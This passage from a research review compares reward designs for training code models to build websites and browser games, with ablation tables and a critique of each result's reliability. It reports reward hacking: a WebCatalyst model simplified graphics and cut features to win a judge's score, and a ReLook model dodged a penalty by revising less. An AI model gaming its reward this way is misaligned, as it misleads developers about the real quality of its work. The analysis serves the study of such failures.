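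Lu and colleagues conclude that both signals are necessary, but they don't explain why combining them helps so much. One possible reason is that the GUI agent tests only the steps that the policy model has already rated attractive enough, so a reward from the GUI agent's grade alone would carry little information about the other steps. Adding a second grade may also help by breaking ties, since both grades are whole numbers and many steps must get the same one.

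Luck may also explain part of the 5.0-point lead over the GUI agent's grade alone. If the 647 tests were independent, that lead would be about 1.9 standard errors. But tests on the same website aren't independent, since a site that fails to load fails all of them, and the team reports only one trained model for each reward. The direction of the effect is plausible, but estimating its size would require repeating the experiment.

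The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-32B both supplied feedback during training and ran the functional tests afterwards, so a policy model that had learned to suit this agent would get a higher functional score. The gain in appearance score from 3.4 to 3.7 doesn't have this weakness, because GPT-4o graded appearance in the benchmark.

Human annotators accepted 93% to 96% of the screenshot grades and 89% to 93% of the GUI agent's grades. But they saw each grade before deciding whether it was accurate, which probably made them more likely to accept it. The websites they checked were also written by larger models than the small ones in the ablation.

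The two kinds of feedback have different effects even without training. Lu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, revise its websites using different feedback. Adding comments on screenshots raised the appearance grade from 3.0 to 3.6, but functional accuracy only from 45.9% to 46.6%. Adding the GUI agent's comments as well raised accuracy to 49.9% but lowered the appearance grade to 3.4. Lu and colleagues suggest that repairing a function sometimes damaged the page's appearance.

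### Games that worked better and looked worse

In WebCatalyst, training on interaction caused a much larger loss of visual quality. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mainly on requests for small browser games. Once the agent has played a game and the first judge has scored each action, the final judge rates the whole game on seven qualities. Their weighted average is

$$0.20\,(q_1 + q_2) + 0.15\,(q_3 + q_4) + 0.10\,(q_5 + q_6 + q_7)$$

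where $q_1$ is the reliability of the interaction, $q_2$ how well the game fits the request, $q_3$ visual stability and $q_4$ the beauty of the screenshots. The last three are the clarity of the feedback, how easily a player can read the state of the game, and progress in the game.

The judge also caps a game's score at 35 out of 100 if the start button doesn't work, and at 60 if something blocks the main activity. Wang and colleagues call the whole arrangement the *GUI assessor*.

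The assessor combines looks and function into one number. Training with that number as the only reward raised the function score on a benchmark of 156 mini-games from 56.1 to 60.5, but lowered the aesthetics score from 81.5 to 71.3. The overall score, the average of the two, fell from 68.8 to 65.9.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking. The policy model learned to simplify the graphics and leave out features, keeping a few interactions that were easy to verify. A simpler game has fewer parts that can break, and the judge tended to overlook the loss of visual quality when the game worked better.

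The weights could produce a similar result even with a perfect judge. Suppose a plainer version of a game loses 30 points for beauty but gains 25 for reliability. With weights of 0.15 for beauty and 0.20 for reliability, the average loses 4.5 points and gains 5, so the plainer game gets a higher reward, with a net gain of 0.5 points. If the judge notices only half of the visual loss, the net gain grows to 2.75 points.

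Tests on ordinary websites did not reveal the problem. The same model's accuracy on WebGen-Bench rose from 48.8% to 52.2%, so a team that used only that benchmark would have concluded that the reward was working.

### The Visual Anchor

Wang and colleagues corrected the reward with a *Visual Anchor*, a penalty for looking worse than a reference. Before training, GPT-5.5 writes a game for every request, and the GUI assessor plays it. The system keeps the highest-scoring screenshot, which avoids judging a game by its loading screen. It selects a screenshot from each rollout in the same way.

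A vision-language model then compares the two images and returns a penalty *D* from 0 to 100. The penalty is 0 if the new game looks as good as the reference or better. A slightly worse game gets up to 20, and a noticeably worse one between 21 and 50. If the two screenshots had similar scores, the judge's instructions are to give no penalty unless the difference is obvious. With $R_{\text{GUI}}$ as the assessor's score, the reward becomes

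$$r = \frac{R_{\text{GUI}} - D}{100}$$

Suppose the assessor gives a plain game 72 points and a more detailed one 68. Without the anchor, training favours the plain game. If the plain game looks noticeably worse than the reference and gets a 30-point penalty, its reward falls to 0.42. The detailed game gets no penalty, so its reward stays at 0.68.

The anchor gives no bonus for looking better than the reference. Once every rollout in a group looks at least as good as the reference, the anchor no longer affects their advantages, and the assessor's score alone determines their ranking. This makes it harder for the policy model to gain reward through decoration.

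The team added the parts one at a time:

| Training | Game function | Game aesthetics | Game total | WebGen-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 56.1 | 81.5 | 68.8 | 48.8 |
| GUI assessor | 60.5 | 71.3 | 65.9 | 52.2 |
| With anchor from the base model's pages | 57.3 | 82.7 | 70.0 | 55.5 |
| With anchor from GPT-5.5's pages | 58.2 | 82.3 | 70.3 | 56.8 |
| With GPT-5.5 anchor and Action-Trace Credit | 63.2 | 87.5 | 75.3 | 56.9 |

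The GPT-5.5 anchor raised the aesthetics score by 11 points, slightly more than the 10 points the games had lost. The function score fell from 60.5 to 58.2, losing about half of what the assessor had gained. That drop may be partly chance. If the scores of individual games have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of an average over 156 games is 1.6 points. The aesthetics gain is far too large for chance in the evaluation to explain.

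References from the base model worked almost as well as GPT-5.5's, so the anchor doesn't depend on copying a stronger model's designs. It mainly keeps the policy model from losing visual quality it already had. Later in training, however, several scores fell with the base model's references but stayed fairly stable with GPT-5.5's. Wang and colleagues suggest that weaker references let the graphics degrade further before a penalty applies.

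This ablation supports including a separate check of the page's appearance when the rest of the reward comes from using the page. It doesn't measure what the interactive test adds to a visual reward, because no run used the visual comparison without the assessor.

The evidence is stronger than WebGen-Agent's in one respect, because GPT-5.6 Terra judged the games in training, while the mini-game benchmark used other models to play and review them. The loss and recovery of aesthetics are therefore unlikely to be specific to one judge. But Wang and colleagues list only one random seed for training, and they used human page ratings to check the judge's accuracy, not to compare the models in this table.

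### Rewards without any clicking

ReLook's reward comes from a critic, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, that scores each page from its code and screenshots, and includes no interactive test. Li and colleagues multiply the critic's score by a factor that falls from 1 to 0 as the output grows from 12,000 to 14,000 tokens, which discourages repetition. The critic also writes advice that the policy model can use to revise the page.

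The revisions sometimes made pages worse. Li and colleagues first penalized this, but the model learned to avoid the penalty by revising less often. They then introduced a rule called *Forced Optimization*, under which a revision enters the rollout only if it scores higher than every earlier version. If it doesn't, the model tries again, up to ten times, and then stops revising.

They tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 300 tasks from ArtifactsBench as they added each part:

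| Training | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 21.59 |
| Visual reward | 24.89 |
| With zero reward for pages that don't render | 25.84 |
| With Forced Optimization | 27.88 |

The visual reward added 3.3 points and Forced Optimization added 2.0, although Li and colleagues describe Forced Optimization as the part with the largest effect. The 3.3-point gain comes from comparing reinforcement learning with no reinforcement learning, so it shows that a model can learn from a screenshot judge. It doesn't show whether the model would learn more from a judge that reads only code, or from a reward that also tests the buttons.

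The acceptance rule is vulnerable to noisy scores because Li and colleagues don't score an accepted page again. If the model writes ten revisions that are exactly as good as the original, and the critic's errors are independent, the chance that at least one scores higher than the original is 10/11, or about 91%. Many accepted revisions could therefore be no better than the original, though real improvements are still more likely to pass.

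The final score also depends on the critic's help during the test. When the trained model revised its pages without the critic, it scored 25.44 instead of 27.88, only 0.55 points more than the model trained with the visual reward alone. Using the critic also increased the average time per answer from 18 seconds to 123.

The visual reward alone had mixed effects on function. On a set of front-end tasks with unit tests, it lowered the Qwen model's pass rate from 65.00% to 63.25% but raised a Llama model's from 57.50% to 61.75%. The full method improved both models over their results before training, with Qwen reaching 67.50% and Llama 63.75%.

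Li and colleagues used a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to score the ArtifactsBench results. They also had five people compare the full ReLook system with the untrained Qwen model on 100 tasks. The majority preferred ReLook on 50 tasks and the untrained model on 20, and saw no difference on 30. This is good evidence for the system as a whole, but people didn't compare the versions in the ablation.

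WebGen-R1 comes closer to testing a combination of signals, again without a GUI agent. A website that fails the early checks or doesn't build gets zero. For the others, Jiang and colleagues use

$$R = s_{\text{vis}} + 0.1\,s_{\text{err}} + 0.1\,s_{\text{format}}$$

where $s_{\text{vis}}$ is a vision-language model's score from 0 to 5. The term $s_{\text{err}}$ is 1 if the site runs without error messages, and $s_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the policy model puts its reasoning inside the required tags. Running without errors is therefore worth as much as a tenth of a point for appearance.

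Training with this reward raised the functional test pass rate from 20.08% after fine-tuning to 29.21%, even though training did not involve clicking on the websites. The share of websites that opened rose from 30.69% to 95.89%. Much of the functional gain may come from more websites opening, as it did in VisRL.

The team also trained models with weights of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 for each of the two small terms. A weight of 0.1 for both worked best. When the format weight was small, raising the weight on running without errors tended to lower functional success, possibly because the policy model can avoid error messages by writing websites that do less.

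Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o for all visual scoring and GUI testing, in both training and evaluation. Three front-end developers rated 101 websites, and their ratings correlated with the reward model's scores at 0.76. This correlation is reassuring about the reward in general, but it doesn't show which weights produce the websites people prefer.

### Other settings matter as much

Several of these gains are between 3 and 7 points. Changes to things other than the reward formula can have effects of the same size, so an ablation is informative only if its runs also match in those respects.

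One such change is the way training turns rewards into advantages, and choosing the wrong calculation lowered accuracy as much as removing a signal did. When Lu and colleagues kept the sum of the screenshot and GUI grades but also gave each step credit for the rewards of later steps, functional accuracy was 38.7%, no better than after fine-tuning. It was 42.5% when they used only the best step's reward for the whole rollout, and 45.4% when they rewarded each step separately.

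The judge model matters too, because several signals are of little use if the model behind them can't judge the pages well. Wang and colleagues repeated WebCatalyst's training with Qwen3.6-27B, a weaker judge, in place of GPT-5.6 Terra. The mini-game total was 68.9, almost the same as before training, compared with 75.3 with the original judge. Function improved to 62.4, but aesthetics fell to 75.4. With Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model of the same size, the total was 72.4, and accuracy on ordinary websites was 59.0%, which was higher than with GPT-5.6 Terra.

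In WebGen-R1, the number of rollouts per prompt had a similar effect. Functional success was 22.39% with 2 rollouts, 29.21% with 16 and 34.79% with 32. Larger groups give GRPO more pages to compare but need more computation. A reward that takes little computation therefore has an advantage that ablations with equal group sizes don't measure.

The starting model can matter even more. When Jiang and colleagues skipped fine-tuning and trained the base model with the same reward, only 26.82% of the websites opened, compared with 95.89% when they did both.

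Feedback can also help without reinforcement learning. In WebCatalyst, the base model revised its games using the GUI assessor's comments. After two rounds, its total score had risen from 68.8 to 75.2, almost matching the trained model's 75.3 on its first attempt. Training avoids repeating those rounds for every game requested, but a developer who needs only a few pages may do better to use the tests to guide revisions than as a training reward.

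### The comparisons side by side

The table sorts the ablations by what changed between the runs. "Shared judge" means the same model scored pages in training and in the test. The column on people covers only human comparisons of the trained versions.

| What changed | System | Result | Shared judge? | Repeated training? | Did people compare the versions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added interactive test and code score to screenshot score | VisRL | Accuracy +3.0 and +6.4 points on ordinary interfaces, +0.9 and +1.4 on 3D | Unclear | None reported | No |
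| Moved weight from screenshot to interactive test | VisRL | More working pages, lower visual scores | Unclear | None reported | No |
| Added GUI agent's grade to screenshot grade | WebGen-Agent | Accuracy +5.2 points, appearance +0.2 | Yes, for function | None reported | No |
| Added screenshot grade to GUI agent's grade | WebGen-Agent | Accuracy +5.0 points, appearance +0.3 | Yes, for function | None reported | No |
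| Added visual comparison to interactive judge | WebCatalyst | Aesthetics +11.0 points, function −2.3 | No | One seed listed | No |
| Added visual reward to an untrained model | ReLook | Score +3.3 points | No | Three seeds, apparently only for writing the test pages | Only the full system with the base model |
| Raised weight on running without errors | WebGen-R1 | Function tended to fall | Yes | None reported | No |
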